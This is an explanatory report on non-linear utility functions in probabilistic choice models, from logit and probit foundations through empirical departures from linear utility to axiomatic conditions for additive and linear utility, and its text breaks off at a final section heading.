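# Non-linear utility functions in probabilistic choice models

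## What is a probabilistic choice model, and where does the utility function enter?

A probabilistic choice model describes mathematically how people choose one of several options, giving each option a probability and treating none as certain to be chosen. Transport planners use such models to forecast how many commuters will ride a new rail line, and marketing researchers use them to forecast sales of products that have not yet been built. The model relies on a utility function, a formula that turns the properties of an option into a single number for its attractiveness. In most applied work, the formula is a weighted sum, which might subtract a fixed amount for each minute of travel and another for each euro. A non-linear utility function is more flexible. For example, it can let the effect of an extra minute vary with the length of the journey, or make price matter more on slow journeys.

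A well-known early test of probabilistic choice models took place around San Francisco. In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalls that the official 1973 forecast was for the new Bay Area Rapid Transit system to carry about 15 percent of all work trips. His team surveyed individual travellers, modelled their choices and forecast 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of the bus once the trains were running. A forecast of the total can therefore be accurate even when parts of the utility function are wrong.

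### Alternatives, attributes and choice sets

In choice modelling, an alternative is an option a person could choose, and an attribute is a measured property of an alternative, such as its price. The alternatives that a person faces together form the choice set.

Drawing up the choice set takes judgement. Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Logit with multiple alternatives*, start from a list of every travel mode in the population and remove those a given person cannot use, such as driving for someone without a licence or a car, a bus line that is out of reach, or walking when the distance is long. The analyst has to decide what distance counts as long and whether the traveller knows that the bus exists. An analyst who leaves an unavailable alternative in the set will mistake the person's not choosing it for dislike.

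### Why the same person chooses differently on two occasions

A person who faces the same choice set twice does not always choose the same alternative, so utility alone does not determine choice. Thurstone built a theory on this fact in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always find the same one better, and Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate around a most common value. These fluctuations often reverse the order of two specimens that are close in excellence, but seldom do so when the specimens are far apart.

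Economists usually interpret the randomness differently. Train (2009), in *Logit*, splits utility into a part that the researcher knows, up to some parameters, and a remainder that the researcher treats as random. On this interpretation, the traveller may know why she took the bus today (it was raining, or a friend was on board) even though the researcher doesn't. The randomness can also represent differences between people, such as how much they mind waiting.

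The same formulas apply to all these interpretations, but moving from one interpretation to another can require an extra assumption. Thurstone recognized this for the move from one observer who judges many times to many observers who each judge once. He thought the assumption safe as long as prejudices about particular features of the specimens do not split the group.

### Systematic utility, noise and the rule of choice

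A random utility model combines three ingredients. Each alternative i has a systematic utility Vᵢ, which the analyst computes from its attributes. Each also has a noise term εᵢ, a random number that stands for everything else. The chooser then takes the alternative with the highest total,

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ.

In this report, "utility function" means the formula for V. An analyst can change it without changing the noise or the choice rule.

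Take a traveller who can go by bus or by train. The bus takes 40 minutes and costs 2 euros; the train takes 25 minutes and costs 5 euros. Let systematic utility fall by 0.05 for every minute and by 0.2 for every euro:

V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.2 × euros.

The bus then has a systematic utility of −2.00 − 0.40 = −2.40, and the train has −1.25 − 1.00 = −2.25. The train's utility is 0.15 higher because saving 15 minutes adds 0.75 and paying 3 euros more subtracts 0.60.

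It doesn't matter that both utilities are negative, because only the difference between them affects the choice, as Koyejo points out in *Human Preference Models*. Adding 100 to both would not change the traveller's behaviour. A personal characteristic such as income is the same whether she takes the bus or the train, so it cancels out if it enters both utilities with the same weight. It can affect the choice only if its weight differs between alternatives, or if it changes the weight of an attribute such as price.

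The weights also depend on the units. A weight of −0.05 per minute is equivalent to a weight of −3 per hour.

### From noise to the logit formula

A lead of 0.15 makes the train more likely, but how much more likely depends on the noise. The commonest assumption is that the noise terms are independent of one another and follow the Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme value distribution. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) give its distribution function, the probability that the noise stays below a value ε, as

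F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)).

It has a single hump, with a longer tail on the right. Because the distribution is continuous, exact ties have probability zero. Under this assumption the probability of choosing alternative i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole choice set. This is the logit model: choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of systematic utility.

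Bierlaire derives the formula by turning a choice among many alternatives into a choice between two. Call the alternative of interest number 1, and lump the others together as "anything but 1", with a utility equal to the highest among them. What is the distribution of that highest utility? All the others stay below some level u only if each of them does, so the analyst multiplies their Gumbel probabilities:

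exp(−exp(V₂ − u)) × exp(−exp(V₃ − u)) × … = exp(−exp(−u) × [exp(V₂) + exp(V₃) + …]).

The result has the Gumbel form again, so the lumped alternative behaves like a single one with ordinary Gumbel noise and a systematic utility W equal to the logarithm of the sum in square brackets. Few distributions keep their form when we take a maximum, which is the main reason for using the Gumbel distribution here.

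The remaining step uses another property of the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms follows the logistic distribution, so alternative 1 beats the lumped alternative with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − W))) = exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(W)).

Since exp(W) is just the sum of the other exponentials, this is the logit formula.

With only two alternatives the lumping is unnecessary, and the probability is the logistic function of the utility difference:

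P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. In its simplest use, each item has a single score, such as the strength of a sports team, and no attributes. Here, a utility function calculates the score from the item's attributes. The traveller's probability of choosing the train is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.15)) = 0.54, so she takes the train on 54 percent of occasions and the bus on 46 percent.

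The choice is close to a coin flip because the noise is large relative to the difference in utility. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the Gumbel distribution as π²/(6μ²), where μ is a scale parameter that is larger when the noise is smaller. With μ = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.28. At 0.05 units of utility per minute, that is equivalent to about 26 minutes of travel, while a utility difference of 0.15 is equivalent to three minutes.

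Choice data cannot identify μ separately from the weights, because doubling every systematic utility and every noise term would leave every choice unchanged. Analysts conventionally set μ to 1, so the estimated weights include the scale. Bierlaire notes that all alternatives become equally likely as the noise grows without bound, and that the one with the highest systematic utility is always chosen in the limit where the noise shrinks to zero.

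### What happens when the choice set grows

Suppose the choice set also includes a taxi that takes 15 minutes and costs 12 euros. Its systematic utility is −0.75 − 2.40 = −3.15, and the logit formula gives probabilities of 0.44 for the train, 0.38 for the bus and 0.18 for the taxi. Adding the taxi reduces the train and bus probabilities by the same proportion, so the train is still 1.16 times as likely to be chosen as the bus.

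The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this pattern an axiom in 1959. Luce's choice axiom states that the probability of choosing an alternative from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls within some smaller set containing it, times the probability of choosing it from the smaller set alone. For the train, this gives 0.82 × 0.54 = 0.44. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the ratio of two alternatives' choice probabilities does not depend on which other alternatives are available. When every choice probability is above zero, Luce's axiom and IIA are equivalent. IIA keeps the formula simple, but it is also the logit model's most criticized feature, because real alternatives often resemble one another.

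### Normal noise: the probit model

An analyst who prefers the normal distribution to the Gumbel gets the probit model. Let each alternative's noise be normal with variance 1. The difference between two independent terms then has a standard deviation of √2, and

P(1) = Φ((V₁ − V₂) / √2),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. For the train this comes to 0.542, against 0.537 from the logit formula. Two-option data will rarely tell such models apart. Some textbooks set the standard deviation of the difference to 1 instead, which turns the same lead of 0.15 into a probability of 0.56, so nobody should compare weights from a logit and a probit model without first checking how each scales its noise.

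The √2 goes back to Thurstone. Case V, the simplest version of his law, applies the formula in reverse. It converts the observed proportion of judgements in favour of specimen 1 into the corresponding normal deviate, then multiplies this by 1.4142 to get the distance between the two specimens on the psychological scale. For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing of the specimens makes the fluctuations normal, rather than treating normality as an assumption. The spacing of utilities therefore depends on the distribution chosen for the noise, which matters when inferring the shape of a utility function from choices.

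With more than two alternatives, the probit model is laborious to compute because its probabilities are multidimensional integrals with no closed form. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, judged these integrals easy to evaluate numerically for three alternatives, demanding for four or five, and impractical for more. The model does allow its noise terms to be correlated, so that whatever makes a traveller favour the bus today may also make her favour the tram. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a workable way to estimate such a model and presented its freedom from IIA as a chief advantage. Analysts now approximate the integrals by simulation.

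### Origins

The theory has roots in psychology and economics. In 1927 Thurstone modelled choice as a comparison of fluctuating impressions with normally distributed noise. Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), without assuming any noise. According to Train, Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with utility maximisation, and Anthony Marley showed that extreme value noise leads to the logit formula. McFadden then proved the converse, that the logit formula requires extreme value noise, in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1974), which began as a working paper (McFadden, 1972). His interest came from a problem Phoebe Cottingham brought him about how authorities select highway routes. The same models are now used in machine learning. Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human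 Preferences* (2025) covers the Bradley-Terry model and IIA in its opening chapter on foundations, and Koyejo notes that what choice modellers call utility is what reinforcement learning researchers call reward.

### Fitting the weights: the log-likelihood

So far the weights −0.05 and −0.2 have come from nowhere. In practice an analyst estimates them from recorded choices, usually by maximum likelihood. For each recorded choice n, take the probability that the model gave to the alternative the person actually chose. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

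L = Σₙ ln Pₙ(alternative chosen in n).

L is never positive, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. The estimated weights are the ones that maximize L.

Suppose the traveller makes ten trips and takes the train on six of them. The weights above give a log-likelihood of L = 6 × ln 0.537 + 4 × ln 0.463 = −6.81, compared with −6.93 for a model that gives the train a probability of 0.5. The highest value possible for a model that treats the ten trips alike is −6.73, at a train probability of 0.6. Ten trips with the same times and prices cannot identify both weights, because they only provide information about the difference in utility between the two options. To estimate the weights on time and price separately, the analyst needs choice sets in which time and price vary independently.

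A larger example from Bierlaire shows why a model's log-likelihood should be compared with that of a model containing only constants. In 1984 a survey in Pennsylvania recorded which of five telephone plans each of 434 households had. Giving every plan a probability of one fifth yields L = −698.5. Giving each plan its own constant utility, with no attributes, reproduces the sample shares exactly and raises L to about −574.5, a gain of 124 without using price. (Both figures assume that every household could choose any of the five plans, which was not true.) McFadden's index of fit therefore uses the constants-only model as its baseline, and equals 1 minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to the baseline's.

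### Two senses of "linear"

Choice modellers may mean either of two things when they call a utility function linear, and this ambiguity causes much confusion.

A utility is linear in the attributes if it is a weighted sum of the attributes as measured. The bus and train example is linear in this sense, so a minute counts the same on a short trip as on a long one. A utility is linear in the parameters if it is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the attributes, and those functions can be non-linear. Bierlaire, for example, replaces time with its logarithm. Adding five minutes to a 5-minute trip then raises the logarithm by 0.69, while adding five minutes to a 120-minute trip raises it by 0.04, about a seventeenth as much. Utility is now non-linear in time, but the model is still linear in the parameters because the unknown weight multiplies a number that the analyst can compute before fitting.

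| Systematic utility (β and λ to be estimated) | Linear in the attributes? | Linear in the parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ × time + β₂ × price | yes | yes |
| β₁ × ln(time) + β₂ × price | no | yes |
| β₁ × time + β₂ × price² | no | yes |
| β₁ × time + β₂ × price + β₃ × time × price | no | yes |
| β₁ × time^λ + β₂ × price | no | no |

In the last row, the exponent λ is unknown, so we cannot compute the transformed times in advance. Bierlaire lets the weight on cost vary with the traveller's income raised to an unknown power, which makes utility linear in cost for any one person but non-linear in the parameters.

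In this report, "linear utility" means utility that is linear in the attributes, which is an assumption about people's preferences. Utility can also be linear in the parameters, which matters mostly for computation. McFadden notes that the log-likelihood of the logit model is then strictly concave, provided the data can separate the weights, so it has a single peak that a hill-climbing algorithm will find.

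McFadden points out that a weighted sum of fixed functions can still approximate any smooth utility function as closely as one likes, if the functions are suitably chosen. The sum may need many terms, though, and the analyst has to choose them before fitting and then estimate a weight for each.

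## What does a linear utility assume about people, and where do people depart from it?

A utility that is linear in the attributes assumes several things about the chooser. Each extra unit of an attribute counts as much as the one before it. Attributes trade against one another at a fixed rate, and the weight of one does not depend on the level of another. Enough of one desirable attribute makes up for a shortfall in any other, no difference is too small to count, and no attribute has a best level in the middle of its range. People can violate some of these assumptions and still satisfy others.

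### Every extra minute counts the same

Suppose the traveller who chose between bus and train moves further out of town, which adds 80 minutes to each trip. The bus now takes 120 minutes and the train 105. Both systematic utilities fall by 4, but the train's remains 0.15 higher, so the linear model still gives the train a probability of 0.54. Yet saving 15 minutes may matter much less on a two-hour trip than on a 40-minute one.

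Bierlaire's *Choice with multiple alternatives* replaces time with its logarithm. If we do the same here and scale the weight so that the 15 minutes saved on the short trip are still worth 0.75, the same saving on the long trip is worth only 0.21, and the train's probability drops to 0.40.

Bierlaire offers this as a plausible assumption about travellers, without data. Ge, Godager and Wang (2022), in *Exploring physician agency under demand‐side cost sharing*, compared a linear and a curved utility directly. In their experiment, 202 medical students in China took the role of a doctor and chose between two treatments 23 times. Each treatment fixed three sums, all between 5 and 40 yuan: the student's own profit, a "health benefit" paid into the hospital account of a real, seriously ill patient, and cash for that same patient. The experimenters paid out one randomly drawn round.

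The linear model, with three weights, reached a log-likelihood of −2097.5. Adding the squares and products of the three sums raised it to −1985.6. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for each extra parameter and is better when lower, fell from 4200.9 to 3989.1, so the improvement in fit far outweighed the penalty for the six additional weights. The squared terms for profit and health benefit were negative, so each further yuan added less utility than the last. Ge and colleagues found no clear curvature for the patient's cash in this model. They also found that letting the weights differ between students improved the fit more than curvature did, and that a model with both fitted best.

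### Minutes trade for euros at a fixed rate

If the traveller's trip becomes one minute shorter and the fare rises by w euros, the saved minute adds 0.05 to her utility and the higher fare subtracts 0.2w. Her utility stays the same when w = 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, so she will pay up to 25 cents to save a minute, or 15 euros to save an hour.

The same reasoning works for any attribute x. Willingness to pay for a small increase in x is the slope of utility in x divided by the slope of utility in price, with the sign reversed:

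willingness to pay = −(∂V/∂x) / (∂V/∂price).

If utility is linear, the slopes are the coefficients, and the formula becomes −βₓ / β_price. This ratio doesn't depend on the trip's time or price, so the traveller's hour is worth 15 euros on both a short tram ride and an overnight train. The ratio is also convenient because the scale of the noise, which choice data cannot separate from the weights, multiplies both coefficients and cancels.

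For example, Sun and Xu (2026), in *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms in China*, had 417 adults each make eight choices between two hypothetical online consultations priced from 0 to 200 yuan. The coefficient was 0.743 for a recommendation from other people and −0.011 for each yuan of price, so the recommendation was worth 0.743 / 0.011, or about 67.50 yuan.

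Sun and Xu gave each level of a physician's publication count its own coefficient, so its effect on utility could take any shape. Going from 2 articles to 15 was worth 67 yuan, but the next 35 articles added only 14 yuan. A linear utility would have hidden this difference by giving every article the same value. Respondents who imagined a mild illness valued the recommendation at 38 yuan, while those who imagined a severe one valued it at 110 yuan.

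The linear model implies that a medical student would give up 2.65 yuan of profit for one more yuan of health benefit, whatever the amounts involved. In the best-fitting model, the median student would give up 1.65 yuan when the student earned 15 yuan and the patient received 25 in each form, but 2.94 yuan when the student earned 25 and the patient received 15 in each form. A constant rate cannot represent this tendency to give up more when the student has more and the patient has less.

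A wrong shape can also shift the average rate. Van Der Pol, Currie and colleagues (2014), in *Specification of the utility function in discrete choice experiments*, asked members of the public about waiting times for hip and knee replacements and fitted three forms of utility to the answers. The non-linear forms fitted better than the linear form, which gave much higher estimates of how long people would be willing to wait.

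### The weight of one attribute does not depend on the others

A linear utility has no interactions between attributes, but the medical students' choices showed at least two. The more profit a student made, the more they valued an extra yuan for the patient, whether the patient received it as treatment or as cash.

Obermeyer, Treiber and Evangelinos (2014) found an interaction between cost and trip length that is relevant to the bus and train example. In *Thresholds in choice behaviour and the size of travel time savings*, they analysed about 1,600 choices between two rail routes, made by some 180 Swiss commuters. They let the weight on cost vary with the average length of the two trips on offer, and it fell as trips got longer. In the version of their model with linear time, doubling the length cut the weight on cost by 29 percent.

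With that pattern, the extra 3 euros that the traveller who moved out of town pays for the train subtract 0.33 from its utility instead of 0.60, and the train's probability rises from 0.54 to 0.60. Using the logarithm of time lowered the same probability to 0.40. Both changes are reasonable for long trips, but they move the forecast in opposite directions, so an analyst who knows only that the linear form is wrong doesn't yet know which way to correct it.

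People also describe interactions when they explain their choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients, described by six features: years of life the transplant would add, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Two participants said dependent children should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely. One participant gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in another because the patients in the first pair were more alike on the other features.

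### Enough of one thing makes up for any defect

Under the linear formula, a ten-hour bus ride would have the same utility as the 25-minute train if the operator paid the traveller about 139 euros to take it. Nobody would forecast from such an extreme case, but the formula also implies within the ordinary range that a good enough score on one attribute can always make up for a bad score on another.

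Some participants in the kidney study rejected this kind of trade. One called years of life "the number one priority" and would consider dependents only if the two patients were close on years. In difficult comparisons, eight of the 20 gave a single prominent feature as the reason for their choice.

A linear utility can sometimes reproduce a rule of deciding by the most important feature. If three features are all yes-or-no, weights of 4, 2 and 1 always give the higher utility to the patient who is ahead on the most important feature on which the two differ, because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights below it. The rule about close calls is harder to reproduce. Under the participant's rule, a clear lead in years of life wins however many dependents the other patient has, whereas in a linear utility a large enough lead in dependents can always outweigh it.

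Four participants counted points. One gave the first patient three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and the second patient two, for working hours and time spent waiting, then gave extra weight to dependents and years of life. This resembles a weighted sum, but each point reflects only which patient is ahead on a feature. A one-year lead adds the same amount as a ten-year lead, whereas in a linear utility the ten-year lead would count ten times as much.

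These are self-reports from 20 people, and people do not always know how they decide. Keswani and colleagues also chose two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study had found them hard and often changed their answers. Most participants said assigning weights to features and adding them up was close to what they did, although they could not give precise weights. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the kinds of rule people have in mind, but they do not measure how often a linear model would predict the wrong patient.

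### No difference is too small to count

Half of the kidney participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. Three treated dependents as a yes-or-no feature, so one child counted as much as two. Four thought waiting time was important only once it reached about five years, after the interviewer told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. These thresholds give the utility function a step or a bend at some level of the feature.

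Seven participants instead disregarded a feature when the two patients differed only slightly on it. This is a bigger problem for the theory. Suppose a traveller ignores any difference under three minutes when comparing train routes of 30, 28 and 26 minutes. If each route has its own utility, travel time must contribute equally to the utilities of the 30-minute and 28-minute routes, and equally to those of the 28-minute and 26-minute routes. It must therefore contribute equally for 30 and 26 minutes, yet she does notice that four-minute difference. No utility function of a route's own travel time can reproduce her behaviour, because she responds to the difference between two routes.

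Obermeyer and colleagues handle this by transforming the difference between the two routes. In the simplest version, with a threshold of α minutes, a difference smaller than α counts as zero and a larger one counts only by the amount that exceeds α. They first tested the method on 5,000 artificial choices, generated with a threshold of five minutes and a value of time of 10 francs an hour for large savings. The threshold model gave an estimate of 10.67 francs. The linear model gave 7.62, because it fits a single straight line to a response that is flat below the threshold and steep above it.

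The Swiss commuters' choices showed the same pattern:

| Form of the time difference | Threshold (minutes) | Value of an hour, for large savings (francs) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 25.0 | −687.1 |
| Sharp threshold | 2.8 | 34.8 | −684.2 |
| Smooth thresholds (two versions) | 2.2 and 2.3 | 31.8 and 31.9 | −684.7 and −684.8 |

With the sharp threshold, a five-minute saving is worth about 16 francs an hour and a 30-minute saving about 32. The linear model's 25 francs is therefore too high for savings under about ten minutes and too low for longer ones. This could alter decisions about roads and railways, since time savings are usually the largest economic benefit of a transport project.

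The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than the change in francs suggests. Adding the threshold improved the log-likelihood by less than three units over about 1,600 choices, which is significant at the 2 to 3 percent level. The gain was similarly small in the artificial data, which did contain a threshold, at roughly one unit per 500 choices, so a survey of ordinary size could easily miss a real one. Adding the threshold also weakened the apparent effect of trip length on the weight of cost, perhaps because long trips tend to offer larger time differences. An analyst who models only one of these departures may therefore attribute some of the other's effect to it.

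It is also unclear what the threshold represents. Obermeyer and colleagues mention that it may be an artefact of the survey, in which people don't consider how they could rearrange their day to use two spare minutes. They also note a rival explanation from prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains and losses and respond less to each further unit. If this response weakens more for money than for time, small time savings will appear to have a low monetary value even though nobody ignores them.

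### No attribute has a best level in between

A linear utility rises or falls steadily in each attribute, and economists expect it to fall as price rises. Romo-Muñoz, Cabas-Monje and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneity and nonlinearity in consumers’ preferences*, found an exception in Chile, where extra virgin olive oil was still new to many people. They asked 221 consumers to choose among oils that differed in origin, container, size and price (1,900 to 6,100 pesos), or to buy none.

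In the linear model estimated by Romo-Muñoz and colleagues, the coefficient on price for occasional buyers was −0.004 per thousand pesos, indistinguishable from zero. When they added the square of price, both price terms became clearly significant and the log-likelihood rose from −1120.4 to −1050.0. Utility now rose with price up to about 3,400 pesos for regular buyers and 3,500 for occasional ones, then fell. The linear coefficient was close to zero because the rise and the fall cancelled out, not because price hardly mattered to occasional buyers.

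Their explanation is that people who know little about a product take its price as a sign of quality. If so, the departure may come less from people's tastes than from a missing attribute. If the survey had told people how good each oil was, a higher price might have put them off from the start.

Neither model gives a reliable estimate of willingness to pay. In the linear one, dividing the coefficient for a glass bottle by the price coefficient of −0.004 would imply that buyers would pay over 700,000 pesos (more than 1,000 euros) extra for glass instead of plastic. Romo-Muñoz and colleagues rightly declined to calculate it. With the curved utility, they computed the ratio separately for the rising and falling sides of the peak, and concluded that buyers prefer foreign oil in small containers at low prices and Chilean oil in large glass ones at high prices. That conclusion does not follow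 from their model, which has no interaction between price and origin, so the estimated advantage of Chilean oil is the same at every price. The ratio changes sign only because the slope in its denominator does, and where utility rises with price, the ratio does not measure what people would pay.

People can also like the middle levels of an attribute least. *A Conjoint Analysis of Consumer Preferences on Shiitake Mushrooms* surveyed consumers in South Korea, who most valued a price of 13,000 won, followed by 4,000, and disliked the two prices in between. A linear utility would have risen with price throughout. Expensive shiitake are a popular gift there, so the U-shape might not describe any individual. Gift buyers who want a high price and home cooks who want a low one could together produce it.

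### Why analysts keep the linear form

Even so, Ge and colleagues report that a linear sum of the attributes is the most common utility in health economics. Part of its appeal is that it is easy to read, because each attribute has one weight, and the sign of that weight shows whether people like the attribute. Keswani and colleagues give this as one reason researchers favour linear models for moral decisions, where others will want to inspect the rule. They add that a model that is easy to read may not resemble the way people decide.

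Another reason to use a linear utility is that it has fewer weights, and each extra weight needs data. With k attributes, a linear utility has k weights, while a full quadratic has k(k + 3)/2. For the three sums in the medical students' experiment, this means 9 weights instead of 3, and for the seven attributes of an online consultation it would mean 35 instead of 7.

The linear form may also be accurate enough. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so if the fares in a study run from 2 to 3 euros, a linear form misses little curvature. This argument weakens as the range widens. *Treatment Preferences for Acute Allergic Reactions* applies a linear model to prices from 45 to 1,500 Swedish kronor, which makes the step from 500 to 1,500 count about 18 times as much as the step from 45 to 100. The paper cautions that the linearity assumption may not hold and could affect its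 willingness-to-pay estimates.

Sun and Xu tested the assumption by adding the square of price to their model and, separately, by giving each of the four prices its own coefficient. Both tests indicated that utility was not linear in price, but Sun and Xu kept the linear form for their main analysis. One reason was that the simple ratio gives willingness to pay directly, whereas with a curved price effect they would have had to choose a reference price at which to calculate it. Curvature would also have complicated the comparisons they used to study what drives willingness to pay and how it varies between people. They reported that their core findings held under either form.

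That last reason matters most, because the others concern convenience, but it has an exception. In the linear model, respondents appeared to value a reply within 30 minutes at 57 yuan less than one within 60. The effect was no longer significant once Sun and Xu allowed for the curvature in price. Even when a coefficient keeps its sign and significance, its value in yuan can change, because it is calculated by dividing by the slope of price.

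## What must be true of choices for a utility to exist, to be additive, or to be linear?

A non-linear utility function improves a model only if the person's choices follow some utility. Some participants in the kidney interviews ignored small differences between patients, which suggests that their choices may not. Several of the researchers behind those interviews went on to ask what must be true of choices for a utility to exist and to have a simple form. Their paper, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026), lists conditions on choices between two options and derives a form of utility from each group of conditions. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a person picks x when offered x and y.

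### Complementarity gives a formula but not a utility

Complementarity, P(x, y) = 1 − P(y, x), means that the order in which the options are presented does not affect the choice probabilities. A respondent who ticks the left-hand box whenever a question is hard violates it.

If we can list the options one by one, complementarity is already enough to write every choice probability as a function of a difference,

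P(x, y) = g(c(x) − c(y)),

where c assigns each option a number. This looks like a utility model, but it isn't one. In their proof, Cousins and colleagues use powers of two as the numbers. Give three bus routes A, B and C the codes 1, 2 and 4. The codes of A and B then differ by 1, those of B and C by 2, and those of A and C by 3. Because every pair has its own difference, g works as a lookup table that can hold any probabilities at all.

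Suppose the traveller picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70 percent of the time. Her preferences are cyclic, so no route is best. Yet if A, B and C have the codes 1, 2 and 4, and g turns the difference between two codes into a choice probability, setting g(−1) = g(−2) = g(3) = 0.7 fits her choices exactly. The codes 1, 3 and 9 or 4, 2 and 1 would fit equally well with a suitable g, so a larger code doesn't mean a better route.

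### Two more conditions produce a utility

Weak transitivity concerns chains of comparisons. The probabilities for x against y and for y against z must determine the probability for x against z, through a continuous rule f that is the same for all options:

P(x, z) = f(P(x, y), P(y, z)).

In the logit model, multiplying the first two odds gives the third. If the traveller chooses the train over the bus at odds of 2 to 1 and the bus over the taxi at 3 to 1, she chooses the train over the taxi at 6 to 1, a probability of 0.857. The probit model, which assumes normal noise, combines the same two probabilities into 0.865, so it uses a different rule but also satisfies the condition. A person violates the condition if two trios of options have the same first two probabilities but a different third.

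Despite its name, weak transitivity doesn't exclude the circle of bus routes, which satisfies it with f(0.7, 0.7) = 0.3. Codomain span does exclude the circle. It requires that for every option x and every probability between 0 and 1, there is some option y that x beats with exactly that probability. For example, we could adjust the bus's speed and fare until the traveller took the train 10, 50 or 99 percent of the time.

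Much depends on codomain span, which Cousins and colleagues call a technical condition. If x is chosen over y with probability 0.7, and y and z are equally good, then x is also chosen over z with probability 0.7, so f(0.7, 0.5) = 0.7. As the second probability rises gradually from 0.5 to 0.7, the result changes continuously, so it can reach 0.3 only by passing through 0.5. But a result of 0.5 means that x and z are equally good, so y must lose to both equally often, which requires the second probability to be 0.3. Two 70 percent preferences in a row therefore always favour the first option over the last.

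With these three conditions in place, choices follow a difference in utility:

P(x, y) = σ(V(x) − V(y)),

where σ is a symmetric S-shaped curve such as the logistic. Once we know σ, we can construct the utility by taking the bus as a reference and giving every option the value σ⁻¹(P(option, bus)). In the logit model, this is the logarithm of the option's odds against the bus. The train gets ln 2 = 0.69 and the taxi gets −ln 3 = −1.10. The difference of 1.79 gives back the odds of 6 to 1.

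The economist Gérard Debreu had derived the same form in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, from the condition that if a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a beats c at least as often as b beats d. Neither result limits how V depends on the attributes. Cousins and colleagues prove that if people also choose among three or more options and obey Luce's choice axiom, then σ must be logistic, because under the axiom the odds of choosing a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c.

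Real choices rarely satisfy codomain span exactly. The curve σ never reaches 0 or 1, so the traveller must sometimes take a bus that is slower and more expensive than an otherwise identical one. One of the two kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues analyse has four features with three levels each, which gives only 81 possible patients, too few for every probability to occur. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, call this kind of condition structural. A structural condition restricts the situations that a theorem covers, whereas a necessary condition must hold wherever the numerical representation exists. A person whose choices fail a structural condition may therefore still have a utility.

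### When each attribute contributes separately

Suppose we know how often people would choose a faster version of a train over the original, and how often they would choose a cheaper version. Under noninteractive compositionality, these two probabilities determine how often they would choose a version that is both faster and cheaper over the original. In an additive logit model, if the odds are 2 to 1 for the faster train and 3 to 1 for the cheaper one, they are 6 to 1 for the train with both improvements.

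From this condition and the earlier ones, Cousins and colleagues derive an additive utility,

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …,

with one function per attribute, each of any shape. As they word it, however, the condition is too weak for that conclusion. Suppose each option has two positive scores, a and b, and a person chooses between options in proportion to a + b. If improving a multiplies the total by r and improving b multiplies it by s, then doing both multiplies it by r + s − 1. The two separate probabilities therefore determine the joint one, and the other conditions hold too. Yet the utility is ln(a + b), which is not a sum of one function per attribute. When two options share a = 1 and have b = 1 and b = 3, the person picks the second 67 percent of the time. When they share a = 10 instead, the totals are 11 and 13, and the figure drops to 54 percent. In an additive utility, an attribute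 on which two options agree always cancels.

The theorem holds under the stronger condition that, when two options differ in only one attribute, the choice between them doesn't depend on the levels they share. The difference in utility between two fares is then the same at every travel time, and adding these differences one attribute at a time gives an additive utility. The medical students who valued a yuan for the patient more when their own profit was higher would violate this condition.

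People whose choices break this rule may still satisfy a looser condition. Conditionally interactive compositionality sets some attributes aside as condition features, which may interact with anything, and applies the rule only to the remaining attributes. With the same repair, the utility becomes a decision tree with an additive utility at each leaf. For example, the tree might branch on a patient's number of dependents, with a separate additive utility for the other features on each branch. Cousins and colleagues fitted a model of this form to one participant, in which extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. Each additional condition feature makes the rule less restrictive. When only one attribute remains outside the condition set, any utility satisfies the rule because there are no two ordinary attributes left to combine.

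### Linearity needs an assumption of its own

None of these conditions makes utility linear. Cousins and colleagues obtain the linear form by also assuming that σ⁻¹(P(x, y)) is a weighted sum of the differences in attributes, which they call σ-linearity. This assumption restates the linear model, so deriving linearity from it gives no new reason to believe that utility is linear.

If utility is linear, adding the same amount to an attribute of both options leaves the choice probability unchanged, as when the traveller moved out of town and both her trips became 80 minutes longer. Conversely, if the probability stays unchanged for every attribute and every amount, and utility changes continuously, then an extra minute must have the same effect no matter which trip we add it to, and utility must be a weighted sum of the attributes.

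Cousins and colleagues also consider monotonicity, a much milder assumption. When attributes are coded so that higher is better, it requires that an option at least as high as another on every attribute be chosen over it at least half the time. Each function in the sum can then curve but never decrease. The Chilean olive oil buyers, whose utility rose with price and then fell, would violate even this assumption.

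### Double cancellation, a test that needs only a ranking

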